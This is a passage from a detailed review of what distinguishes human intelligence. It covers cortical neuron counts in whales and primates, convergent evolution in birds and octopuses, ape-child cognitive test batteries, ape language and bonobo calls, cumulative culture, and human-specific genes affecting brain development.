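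The prediction is good for the whole brain but weaker for the cortex, which has 36% fewer neurons than predicted. That gap is barely visible on a graph that runs from mice to elephants, but it could matter when comparing people with apes. Herculano-Houzel thinks the benefits of extra neurons could grow faster than their number, because neurons work in combination, and might increase sharply past some threshold, so the thesis doesn't imply that a person is three times as clever as a gorilla.

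### How many neurons does a whale have?

Long-finned pilot whales may have more cortical neurons than people. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) estimated that ten of these whales had an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, almost twice the human number found by the same method. They used stereology, which involves counting cells in small samples of sliced tissue and scaling up to the whole volume. If this estimate is right, humans don't rank first in cortical neuron count, just as they don't in brain size.

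Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) reply in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* that stereology has greatly exaggerated the neuron counts. They dissolved half of one minke whale's brain, doubled the count and got 3.2 billion cortical neurons, compared with 12.8 billion in an earlier stereological study. Their figure is close to the 3.4 billion that the rule for non-primate mammals predicts. A similar rule gives about 3 billion for a related species, the short-finned pilot whale.

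Their main explanation for the discrepancy is that the stereologists counted too few cells, but small samples alone are unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference. The pilot whale study counted an average of 198 neurons per brain, and a random sample of that size has an error of only about 7% (1/√198). Random errors should also make some estimates too low as well as some too high, yet all ten pilot whales came out between 29 and 46 billion neurons.

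The new count could also be wrong, because the antibody may have failed to mark some neurons. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues point out that their number of non-neuronal cells agrees fairly well with the earlier study's, but 10 billion missed neurons would hardly have been noticeable among the 133 billion other cells in the cortex. The low figure still looks more plausible, because it fits a pattern found in dozens of other mammals, whereas the high one would make whales an extreme exception. The team preserved the other half of the brain, so it may be possible to test both methods on the same animal.

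Comparing species by neuron count, even an accurate one, means assuming that their neurons do equally useful work. The minke whale's cortical neurons have fewer branches and fewer points for receiving signals than a giraffe's, and some of their energy may go into keeping the brain warm in cold water. The whale has 3.2 billion cortical neurons, but that would rank it between monkeys and great apes only if these differences didn't matter.

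### What may be distinctive besides number

Some parts of the human brain have grown much more than others. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (Barton and Barrett, 2025) cites a comparison in which the first visual area of the human cortex is about twice the size of a macaque's, while the areas that process its output further are about seven times the size. These later areas also contribute to attention, working memory and handling numbers. There is more disagreement about whether the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, is relatively enlarged in humans. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* repeats old figures that give it nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees, while Herculano-Houzel says modern measurements have overturned the idea.

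In primates, the number of long-range connections grows more slowly than the number of cortical neurons. According to *In the Light of Evolution*, the number of neurons that send fibres through the white matter, the brain's long-range wiring, grows in proportion to N^0.841, where N is the number of cortical neurons. Ten times as many cortical neurons therefore bring only about seven times as many long-range fibres. The human cortex probably relies on dense local connections and relatively few long ones, which still let a signal pass between any two neurons in a few steps. This continues a primate trend, so a higher share of long-range wiring probably doesn't distinguish the human brain.

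Individual human neurons seem unusual. *Exploring the singularity of human neurons* (Libé-Philippot, 2025) reviews recordings from living tissue that surgeons removed during operations. Human neurons are larger than those of other primates, with more elaborate branches and more synapses. They also need more input before they fire, but can sustain long trains of pulses during cognitive tasks. Libé-Philippot suggests that this lower excitability may keep signals accurate in cells with so many inputs, though its effect on whole circuits is unknown.

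Larger neurons could help to explain the shortfall in the cortex, because fewer of them fit in the same space. By Herculano-Houzel's figures, the human cortex has about 13,000 neurons per milligram, compared with the 17,700 predicted for a primate.

The human brain also develops very slowly. The main period of synapse formation lasts about 5 to 10 years in people, months in macaques and weeks in mice. Human neurons transplanted into a mouse's brain still mature at a human pace, so the timing comes largely from the cells themselves. Slower growth gives experience more time to shape the connections, which many neuroscientists think improves learning. But slow growth also comes with a longer childhood and more teaching, so its separate effect is hard to measure.

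### Birds reached similar abilities by another route

Convergent evolution is the independent evolution of a similar trait in separate lineages, such as wings in birds and bats. Intelligence may have evolved this way in crows and apes. Their forebrains have evolved separately since the mammal line split from the line of reptiles and birds, and look very different. The mammalian neocortex has layers, while most of a bird's pallium consists of clusters of cells.

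Birds make up for small brains by packing neurons tightly. *Bird brains* reports that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, and a larger share of them in the forebrain. This helps explain how a raven can have over a billion neurons in its pallium.

Bird and mammal brain circuits also have much in common. According to *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL* (2026), one region of a bird's visual system responds to simple features such as colour and orientation, then passes signals to another that recognises whole objects. Mammals process images in a similar sequence. Researchers have even found layers and columns in the bird pallium, but *Conscious birds* (2025) notes that these occur only in the sensory areas. The areas that combine information from different senses lack them, so complex cognition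 doesn't seem to need a layered cortex.

Similar circuits could have been inherited from the common ancestor instead of evolving separately. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues investigated this in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (2025) by recording when neurons formed, and which genes were active in them, in developing chicks, geckos and mice. Neurons with equivalent functions formed at different times and in different parts of the embryonic brain. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compares the result to the wings of birds and bats.

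A second 2025 study, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, compared cell types in chickens, mice and reptiles. Most inhibitory neurons, which reduce the activity of other neurons, belonged to types that the animals shared. Excitatory neurons, which activate others, were similar in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, but had diverged elsewhere in the pallium. So birds and mammals inherited some of the same cell types but evolved different circuits from them.

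This is good evidence that sensory circuits converged, but weaker evidence about intelligence, because chickens also have the bird type of pallium and are not considered as intelligent as apes. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs during vertebrate forebrain evolution* (2026) also stresses how much vertebrate cell types have in common despite differences in anatomy. It describes which forebrain regions correspond across species as unresolved.

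### Octopuses, and whether intelligence can converge

Octopuses, Moravec's example of separately evolved intelligence, are a more independent case than birds. They solve problems and use tools, but most of their neurons are in their arms, and a severed arm keeps exploring its surroundings for a while. The brain regions that control their movement have no map of the body like the one in mammals. Most octopuses also live alone and die young, unlike apes and crows.

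Barton and Barrett argue that it is a mistake to ask whether such different animals evolved the same intelligence. General intelligence, they say, is an abstraction that psychologists drew from human abilities and then looked for in other species. By contrast, an observer can identify flight in a bird or a bat, and engineers can measure the speed of a car or an aeroplane. They also doubt that thinking can be separated from sensing and moving. In one experiment, three species of monkey watched people perform sleight-of-hand tricks, and the tricks' effect depended on whether the monkeys had opposable thumbs. In another, babies who failed a test of remembering where an object was could pass it when researchers put weights on their arms.

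The objection is strong against ranking every species by a single number, such as its count of cortical neurons. It is weaker against the claim that crows and apes can both solve unfamiliar problems, since Barton and Barrett accept that distantly related species can show similar intelligent behaviour. They deny only that similar behaviour means the same process is at work. General intelligence is a matter of what an animal can learn and do, so two species can have it through different processes. Only tests on many kinds of problem, not neuron counts, can show whether an animal has it.

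## Experiments comparing humans with apes and other animals

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) reported one of the broadest comparisons of people and apes on many kinds of problem. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees lived in African sanctuaries, the orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia and the children in a German city. The children had been talking for about a year but had not started school.

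Ten of the tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking food under cups that change places, comparing quantities and choosing a tool that works. The other six were social, such as copying a solution that someone demonstrated or following a person's gaze. The table gives the percentage of correct responses. Theory of mind here means understanding what others see and intend.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
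|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

### The cultural intelligence hypothesis

The children matched the chimpanzees on one kind of task and scored twice as high on the other. If people simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have led by a similar margin on both. The team, which included the psychologist Michael Tomasello, explains the difference with the cultural intelligence hypothesis that humans evolved special skills for communicating with others and learning from them. On this view, children use these skills to absorb their group's language, techniques and ways of counting,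 and that knowledge improves the rest of their thinking. It would also follow that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

The averages make the contrast between physical and social skills look clearer than it is. In one physical task, subjects had a single chance to fetch a reward with a stick, and 74% of chimpanzees managed it compared with 23% of children. Without that task, the children lead the chimpanzees on causality by 80 to 63 and on physical tasks overall by about 5 points. Among the social tasks, the large difference in learning from a demonstration is based on three trials per subject. Leaving it out reduces the children's social lead over the chimpanzees from 38 points to 20. Chimpanzees also pointed at hidden food as reliably as children did. The children were ahead in both areas, though their social lead was still larger.

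Guessing also shrinks differences in scores. If two subjects know the answer to a two-way choice 40% and 60% of the time and otherwise guess, they will score 70% and 80% on average. Subjects could succeed by guessing in 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, so the design of the tests may explain part of the contrast.

Herrmann and colleagues mention another possible interpretation, that humans specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. Their evidence is that the children beat both ape species on the three causality tasks that required a judgement before any action.

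Critics often point out that humans tested the apes, while the children were with an adult of their own species and had a parent in the room. The researchers reply that the apes had grown up with human carers and knew the testing room. Earlier studies using the same social tasks had found no sign that apes did better with a partner of their own species. In a separate test with new people and objects, the children were shyer than the apes.

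This addresses the concern about nervousness better than the concern about human signals. Dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, probably because people have bred them to live with humans. The social tasks may therefore partly measure how closely an animal attends to people.

Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, whose scores were largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens on an adapted version of the tasks. Either these abilities vary little between animals with very different brains, or the tasks are too coarse to detect the variation. If the tasks are too coarse, the tie between children and chimpanzees on the physical tasks is weak evidence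 that the two are equal.

### Information capacity as the alternative

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) defend a version of the general explanation. They argue that people differ from other primates mainly in how much information their brains can store and how quickly they can pass it between systems. A larger capacity would improve language, tool use and social reasoning together, without a separate adaptation for each. They think this larger capacity comes from having more neurons, packed more densely, in the cortex.

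Their best evidence is from tasks with no social content. In one, food lies under whichever of three wooden objects is the odd one out. To reach 90% correct, monkeys needed 3,508 trials, chimpanzees 2,208, and children aged three to five an average of 203. In a game of finding matching pairs among face-down cards, chimpanzees and macaques can keep track of fewer than four cards, while people manage 12. Chimpanzees come closer to people in some tests. After a year of practice, they remembered the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people did, though with six numerals they scored 65% and people scored 80%.

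These comparisons favour people partly because language helps them label and rehearse what they see. But people also did better than baboons at repeating a sequence of taps on different locations, which is hard to put into words. Baboons could reliably repeat up to four taps, and people up to six.

A small increase in memory could produce a qualitative difference in ability. A learner who can hold only three items in mind will never notice that ABAB repeats. Cantlon and Piantadosi tested the idea with a computer model that compares each sequence with the shortest program that would produce it, as in Kolmogorov complexity. For sequences shorter than about four or five items, the program was generally no shorter than the sequence, so even an ideal learner could only memorise them. Longer sequences contained rules that allowed a shorter program. Analogies also involve four items, as in "dog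 is to wolf as cat is to cougar".

They also cite a theorem that a computer can recognise only simple "regular" patterns if its working memory grows more slowly than log(log n), where n is the length of its input. Such a computer can't check, for instance, whether strings of any length have equal numbers of a's and b's. This is weaker support, because the theorem is about memory that grows with the input. Every brain has a fixed size, so it doesn't separate people from apes.

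AI provides another analogy. Developers once built expert knowledge of speech, chess and images into their programs, but general learning methods with more computing power later outperformed those programs. This shows that scale can achieve what people expected to require specialised design, though evolution might have taken a different route. The success of language models is also consistent with the cultural hypothesis, because they learn from text that people have accumulated over centuries.

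### Evidence that would separate the two views

The capacity theory has to explain why two-year-olds did so well on the social tasks in particular. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that learning from others is more demanding than learning alone, because the learner has to keep up with someone else's pace. That could account for the scores on learning from a demonstration. It explains less well why children succeeded at following a person's gaze 45% of the time and chimpanzees 22%, since that task requires remembering very little.

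Researchers could distinguish between the theories by changing how much a task requires subjects to hold in mind while keeping everything else the same. If capacity explains the children's lead, the lead should grow with the number of items and be about as large for mechanical puzzles as for puzzles about other people's intentions. If humans have a special social skill, children should lead on the social puzzles even with only one item to remember, and even against apes with an equal memory span. Measuring how fast the same subjects learn alone and from a demonstrator would also help, but researchers rarely do this in more than one species.

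The evidence gives the capacity theory some support. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys copied one-stage and two-stage solutions to a puzzle box, but only children aged three and four copied a three-stage solution. Among children aged three to five, the ability to handle several relations at once explained 80% of the age-related variation in understanding that someone else holds a false belief. But an ability that explains differences among children may not explain the differences between children and apes. Researchers also have not agreed on how to measure information capacity across species, which makes the theory harder to refute.

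### Teaching language to apes

Early attempts to teach chimpanzees raised by humans to speak all failed. *A Longitudinal Assessment of Vocabulary Retention in Symbol-Competent Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* attributes this partly to their anatomy. Researchers therefore switched to sign language, which a chimpanzee called Washoe learned, and to systems of visual symbols.

A chimpanzee called Sarah learned to use such symbols for objects and for categories such as colour. *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes* reports that when researchers asked her what colour an apple was, she answered with the symbol for red, even though her symbol for "apple" was blue. She also responded correctly to "Sarah insert apple pail banana dish" by putting the apple in the pail and the banana in the dish. She had to group the words correctly to do this, since "pail" and "banana" were next to each other.

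Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up in a laboratory, learned to communicate with symbols and to understand spoken English. According to *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax*, he could distinguish "put oil in tomato" from "put tomato in oil" but seemed to struggle with more deeply structured sentences.

Apes make much less progress in producing language. One project compared a two-year-old child with a two-year-old bonobo who had received similar language training since the age of three months. Over nine months, the child's average utterance grew from 1.9 to 3.2 morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words), while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood longer sentences than it produced, but had trouble with requests such as "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly".

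Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute that trouble to limited memory. A missing capacity for grammar could also cause it, because joining two nouns adds structure as well as length. Sarah's success with two objects and two containers favours the memory explanation, because her symbols were plastic tokens that stayed in view, so she didn't have to remember them as she would the words of a spoken sentence.

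### Do wild bonobos combine meanings?

Experiments with trained apes show what a species can learn, but not what it does in the wild. *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos* (Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend, 2025) looked for compositionality in the calls of wild bonobos, meaning that they combine meaningful parts into larger meaningful wholes. In the simple form, the meanings add up, as in "red car", while in the nontrivial form, one part changes the meaning of the other, as in "fake diamond", which is not a diamond.

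The researchers recorded up to 336 features of the circumstances in which 30 bonobos called, such as what the caller was doing and what happened next. They used a statistical procedure to place 735 observations on a map, with calls from similar circumstances close together. They took a combination of calls as having nontrivial meaning if it lay far from the position expected from its individual calls. They interpreted the high hoot as "pay attention to me" and the low hoot as "I am excited", but the combination as a signal of distress. Townsend infers in the University of Zurich's *Bonobos combine calls* that human ancestors already used compositionality extensively at least 7 million years ago.

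A reanalysis has removed the statistical support for this finding. In *Structure without semantics*, Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026) ran the procedure on 10,000 sets of random data. It found a false effect in 34.5% of them, compared with an expected rate of about 5%, and in 84.3% when the random data had the same gaps as the real data. When they shuffled the call labels in the bonobo data 10,000 times, about 26% of the shuffled versions separated the call types at least as well as the true labels.

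Bonobos might still combine meanings, since the rarest combinations in the data had only five observations and a real effect would be easy to miss. Even a reliable effect can have a simpler explanation. When Japanese tits hear an alert call followed by a recruitment call, they mob a predator. *Compositionality in human and animal communication* describes the possibility that the birds hear two separate messages, "danger" and "come here", and that mobbing is a sensible response to the two.

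### The dispute over recursion

Some linguists think a single operation, recursion, separates human language from animal communication. Recursion places a structure inside another of the same kind. "Mary thinks that it is raining" contains the sentence "it is raining", and "John says that Mary thinks that it is raining" contains the whole sentence about Mary. A speaker with a finite vocabulary can in principle keep extending a sentence this way forever.

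A revised proposal describes a more basic operation, in which the mind joins two elements into a unit and can then join that unit to another element. In "Wendy ate marshmallows", it joins "ate" to "marshmallows" and then joins that unit to "Wendy", which gives the structure {Wendy, {ate, marshmallows}}. Some supporters believe that one mutation produced this ability and that the ability spread to the rest of human thought.

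Critics point out that people use recursion much less than the theory suggests. Some languages don't embed sentences at all, and hardly anyone can follow "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed". Defenders can reply that people know the grammar needed to understand this sentence but can't keep track of it in memory. Someone who can't multiply ten-digit numbers in their head may still know how to multiply, and a patient reader can work out who attacked whom. But if poor memory can hide an ability in people, it can also hide one in apes.

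In one experiment, researchers taught sequences of symbols to Amazonian adults, American adults, American children and macaques. The subjects could extend the sequences to new symbols by keeping a nested structure or by following simple order. The people tended to choose the nested structure, and children with better working memory used it more. The macaques used it only after extra training, and crows later did at least as well as the macaques. These results are evidence that recursion is not exclusive to people, but they are consistent with people having a strong natural tendency to use it.

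*Third‐order self‐embedded vocal motifs in wild orangutans* claims that orangutans nest patterns of sound inside similar patterns. This nesting might resemble grammar only on the surface, because the nested parts of a human sentence also have meanings that depend on one another.

### Learning what no individual invented

Human technology relies on cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and techniques that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. According to the prominent "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis, apes can't start this process because they don't copy know-how. On this view, each ape reinvents a behaviour it could work out alone, and other apes only draw its attention to the right place or object.

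van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this on 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None of them worked this out in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each of two groups and let the others watch. Fourteen learned the skill, each after seeing it at least nine times, and the order in which they learned it fitted who had watched whom.

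This is good evidence against the strict hypothesis, although a chimpanzee might have found the solution alone with more time. It also changes the interpretation of the 2007 battery, in which chimpanzees scored 10% on learning from a demonstration. They may be able to learn this way but need many more demonstrations than a child does, as the capacity theory would predict.

Even bumblebees can learn things from others that they don't discover alone. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Bridges, Royka and colleagues built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, before it could push a red tab and reach sugar water. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 to 72 hours over 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. The researchers needed two days to train a demonstrator and had to add a temporary reward for the first step.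 Of 15 bees that foraged alongside a demonstrator, 5 learned the whole sequence without that reward, in at most about 13 hours.

If an insect can learn what it can't invent, that ability probably doesn't set people apart. But in both experiments, humans supplied the invention, and the animals only passed it on. Cumulative culture also requires learners to repeatedly improve what they receive. Homing pigeons seem to do this. When researchers keep replacing one bird in a pair with a newcomer, the pair's routes become more efficient over successive generations, though a single pigeon might have found the final route unaided. Animals fail to learn some other skills even with help. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports that four chimpanzees failed to learn stone flaking under any of six kinds of demonstration.

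Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, accept that animals can accumulate cultural changes and copy them accurately. Humpback whale songs, for example, spread between groups and become more complex (Arizona State University, *What makes human culture unique?*, 2024). Morgan and Feldman propose that human culture differs in being open-ended, with no apparent limit on what it can come to include.

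This matches the historical record well, but it describes the difference more than it explains it. The difference may arise because people routinely use one tool to make another, while animals rarely do. Chimpanzees use about 20 kinds of tool, mostly by applying one object directly to another. If each new tool can help make the next, the number of possible inventions keeps growing. People may use tools to make tools because they can plan longer sequences of steps or because they learn such sequences from others, so both theories could explain it.

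### Apes weighing evidence

Recent studies have found more reasoning in apes than many researchers expected. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues showed chimpanzees evidence that food was in one place, then evidence that it was in another. The chimpanzees kept their first choice when the new evidence was weaker and tended to change it when the new evidence was stronger.

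*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026) describes a more difficult version with 22 chimpanzees. An animal might choose a container because something rattled inside, and then see the experimenter take out a stone. The stone is not evidence about the other container, but it removes the reason for the first choice. Chimpanzees switched more often in such cases than when the experimenter took out a leaf, which could not have made the noise. The abstract also reports that chimpanzees considered whether a competitor had seen evidence, though that result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043).

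Apes do less well at logical deduction. In the four-cup task, researchers hide one treat in each of two pairs of cups and then reveal the contents of one cup. If it is empty, its partner must contain a treat, so the ape should stay with that pair. If it holds the treat, the ape should switch to the other pair. A perfect reasoner would switch 0% of the time after seeing an empty cup and 100% after seeing a treat, while a random chooser would switch 66% of the time in both cases. *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* (2025) reports rates of 60% and 69% for its whole group of apes, compared with 52% and 85% for chimpanzees in an earlier study. The earlier chimpanzees seem to have used what they saw as a clue to where a treat was likely to be, not as proof.

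In 2026 researchers reported that Kanzi could keep track of imaginary objects. They pretended to pour juice into two cups and then pretended to empty one, and Kanzi pointed to the cup that still "contained" juice 68% of the time. Given a choice between real and pretend juice, he chose the real one almost 80% of the time, so he was probably not confusing the two. Tomasello said in *Can apes play pretend?* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) that picturing juice differs from keeping up a pretence, and that he would want to see Kanzi pretend to pour. Another sceptic, Daniel Povinelli, told *Scientific American* that Kanzi may just have noticed which cup the researcher had left alone.

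### Motivation, upbringing and bodies

An animal can fail a test without lacking the ability being tested. In *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?* (2025), chimpanzees didn't use an on-screen competitor's preferences to predict its behaviour. The researchers list several possible reasons, including small rewards, indistinct images and a habit of choosing one side. An animal can also pass a test without having the ability. In *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring when a hidden breadstick is intact or broken* (2026), only one of 12 apes passed the first experiment, and the researchers acknowledge that the apes that passed the follow-ups might have learned a trick during the experiments. Barton and Barrett add that complicated behaviour doesn't have to come from a complicated mental process.

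How widely a result applies depends on the subjects' upbringing. Kanzi, a bonobo, spent his life among people and symbols, so his abilities show what a bonobo can develop rather than what bonobos usually do. Children from one German city are also a narrow sample of humanity. Physical skill affects results too, because every answer requires a movement. The two-year-olds may have done badly with the stick because they were clumsy.

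If even one other species passes a carefully controlled test of an ability, that can refute the claim that only humans have it. Proving that a species lacks an ability is much harder. The most reliable comparisons contrast the same animals' scores on different kinds of task. Bored or frightened chimpanzees would have done badly on all of the 2007 tasks, but the chimpanzees tested did as well as the children on the physical ones. Low motivation therefore can't explain their social scores, although their difficulty in reading human signals still might.

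## Genetic and laboratory evidence for human-specific brain changes

Even apes that grow up among people don't learn to use language as children do, so some of the difference between the species must be inherited. Geneticists have found millions of places where human DNA differs from that of apes. In the past decade or so, they have started testing a few of these differences in living brain tissue.

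### Finding and testing a candidate

Where the human and chimpanzee genomes align, they differ at about 1.23% of positions, as Li, Shi and Li (2025) note in *The human intelligence evolved from proximal cis-regulatory saltations*. That is about 35 million single-letter differences. Lancaster puts the total difference at about 4%, which includes stretches of DNA that one species has gained, lost or rearranged.

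When humans and chimpanzees have different DNA letters at the same position, geneticists look at a third species to find out which of the two changed. If gorillas have the same letter as chimpanzees, the change probably happened on the human branch. Neanderthal and Denisovan genomes then help to date it. A change that all three human groups share probably occurred before they split about 600,000 years ago. Biologists call such changes "human-specific" and those found only in people today "modern human-specific".

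Most of these changes probably have no effect, and many of the others affect other parts of the body. Lancaster points out that a change affecting cell division could have spread because it increased sperm production. Researchers therefore focus on genes active in the fetal brain, especially in the precursor cells that produce neurons.

Researchers can't experiment on human fetuses in the womb, and ethical rules bar them from using fetal chimpanzee brains. Instead they use brain organoids, pieces of tissue a few millimetres wide that grow from stem cells and reproduce some features of a fetal brain. They also add human genes to mice, ferrets and monkeys to see what the genes can do, and remove them from human tissue to see whether the tissue needs them.

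### Genes that multiply precursor cells

A human fetus produces its cortical neurons in about 112 days. Lancaster calculates that it has to make almost 3 million extra neurons an hour to end up with roughly 8 billion more than other great apes. This may not require a very different process, because the final number would double if every precursor cell doubled one more time before making neurons.

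The best-studied candidate is the gene ARHGAP11B, which arose about 5 million years ago when part of an older gene was accidentally duplicated. A later change of one DNA letter gave its protein a new ending. In experiments, the gene's effect on the brain comes from that version. *The Gliocentric Brain* notes that Neanderthals and Denisovans had the gene too, so it can't explain any difference between them and us.

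The gene ARHGAP11B acts on basal progenitors, precursor cells that lie away from the brain's fluid-filled cavities and can divide several times. In *Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*, Fischer, Fernández Ortuño and colleagues (2022) added the gene to chimpanzee brain organoids. Two days later, the share of treated cells that had become basal progenitors was twice that in untreated organoids, a gain of about ten percentage points. When they blocked the gene's protein in human organoids, the number of dividing basal progenitors fell to the chimpanzee level.

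The gene has similar effects in animals. In *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*, Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018) found that ferrets with the gene produced neurons for longer and had more of them in the upper layers of the cortex. In marmosets, small monkeys with smooth brains, the gene slightly enlarged the brain and added a fold. Fischer and colleagues also cite a strain of mice in which it increased both cortex size and cognitive ability.

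Fischer and colleagues conclude that ARHGAP11B is necessary and sufficient for human levels of basal progenitors. Lancaster gives two reasons for caution. The gene thickens the upper layers of a marmoset's cortex, but those layers are no thicker in humans than in other apes. Also, a database of 76,215 genomes from healthy people includes several with no working copy of the gene. A healthy brain therefore doesn't seem to depend on it, although other genes may compensate for its loss.

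The evidence for the NOTCH2NL genes is somewhat better. Humans have three working versions, while other apes have only a version that doesn't work. The genes lie in a region of chromosome 1 where some people are missing a stretch of DNA and others have an extra copy of it. Among people missing the stretch, 72% have an unusually small head, and among those with an extra copy, 42% have an unusually large one. The region contains other genes, so this alone doesn't show that NOTCH2NL is responsible. But when researchers removed two of the three genes from human organoids, precursor cells turned into neurons too early, leaving fewer to keep dividing.

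Nobody in the database lacks both copies of one of these genes, NOTCH2NLA. Lancaster takes this as evidence that the gene is important, but it is weak evidence if broken copies are rare. If one copy in 1,000 were broken, only about one person in a million would inherit two broken copies, so a database of this size would probably contain no such person even if the gene did nothing.

Genes can also work together. Eşiyok, Liutikaite and colleagues tested two neighbouring genes in mouse embryos and chimpanzee organoids in *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance* (2025). NOTCH2NLB increased the number of precursor cells lining the brain's cavities. NBPF14 changed the angle at which those cells divided, so that more of their offspring moved outwards and became basal progenitors. With both genes active, the number of basal progenitors grew without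 depleting the precursors lining the cavities.

A change even earlier in development may fit human anatomy best. In human organoids, the first brain cells spend longer in a fast-dividing stage than in gorilla or chimpanzee organoids, so the brain starts with more founder cells. This would widen the cortex without thickening its layers, which matches human anatomy. Altering the gene ZEB2 reproduced the difference between the species, but nobody has shown that human-specific changes near this gene cause it.

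### Genes that slow down synapses

Two other human-specific genes, SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C, affect how quickly neurons mature. They are incomplete copies of an older gene, SRGAP2, and arose around the same time as the genus *Homo*. In mice, SRGAP2C interferes with the original gene, so synapses mature more slowly but end up more numerous. Libé-Philippot reports that the mice also learn better.

Libé-Philippot also describes an experiment in which researchers reduced the activity of both genes in human neurons and transplanted the neurons into mouse brains. After 18 months, the density of synapses was similar to that in children aged 5 to 10. So human neurons seem to need these genes to mature at their usual slow pace. This slow pace may also protect the brain. People with only one working copy of a related gene, SYNGAP1, form synapses too early and often have an intellectual disability or autism.

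Researchers disagree about how essential the genes SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C are. Libé-Philippot describes SRGAP2C as difficult for people to do without, whereas Lancaster found healthy people with no working copy of it, and others with no working copy of SRGAP2B. Each gene may be able to compensate for the loss of the other.

### Changes in gene control

In 1975, Mary-Claire King and Allan Wilson proposed that humans and chimpanzees differ mainly in how their genes are controlled. Some of the best candidates for these differences are human accelerated regions, stretches of DNA that stayed nearly the same in other mammals but changed rapidly in the human lineage. Geneticists have identified about 3,000, averaging 260 DNA letters in length, and 96% lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins. Many are enhancers, which increase the activity of genes, often nearby ones.

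Laboratories can test thousands of such regions at once by attaching the human and chimpanzee versions to a marker gene and comparing its activity. In several studies, activity differed between the two versions for 30% to 60% of the regions tested. Lancaster expects only a very small percentage to matter much for the brain. One that may matter is an enhancer that controls a gene called FZD8. Mice in which the human version drove extra FZD8 activity had more dividing precursor cells and a slightly larger cortex.

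*An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* (Tan, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) examines a DNA region called HAR123. Nine of its 442 letters differ between humans and chimpanzees. Human stem cells without it had trouble forming neural precursors. The chimpanzee version largely fixed the problem, though more cells remained at earlier stages. The human version was active in the forebrain of five of nine mouse embryos and the chimpanzee version in one of ten, a difference that could just about be due to chance.

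The team also deleted HAR123 from mice. The animals learned the location of a target normally but had trouble learning its new location after the researchers moved it. This suggests that the enhancer contributes to flexible learning in mice, but it doesn't show what the nine human changes do. To find out, researchers would have to compare mice carrying the human version with mice carrying the chimpanzee version.

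Studying a single genomic region may reveal little. *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* (2026) identifies several hundred regions that differ between species in one type of basal progenitor. According to the paper, many changes in gene control probably have effects too small to detect easily.

### What separates modern humans from Neanderthals

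Very few proteins differ consistently between modern humans and Neanderthals. *Reduced purine biosynthesis in humans after their divergence from Neandertals* (2021) counts about a hundred genes in which almost everyone today has a changed amino acid (a building block of proteins), while Neanderthals and Denisovans kept the ape-like one.

The list of genetic changes that all living people share keeps getting shorter. In *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues (2025) searched the DNA of about 455,000 British volunteers at 37 positions where everyone alive was thought to have the modern version, and found carriers of the archaic version at 17. Some Neanderthals also had two changes in the gene KNL1 that geneticists had believed were unique to modern humans. They probably acquired these changes by interbreeding with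 modern humans.

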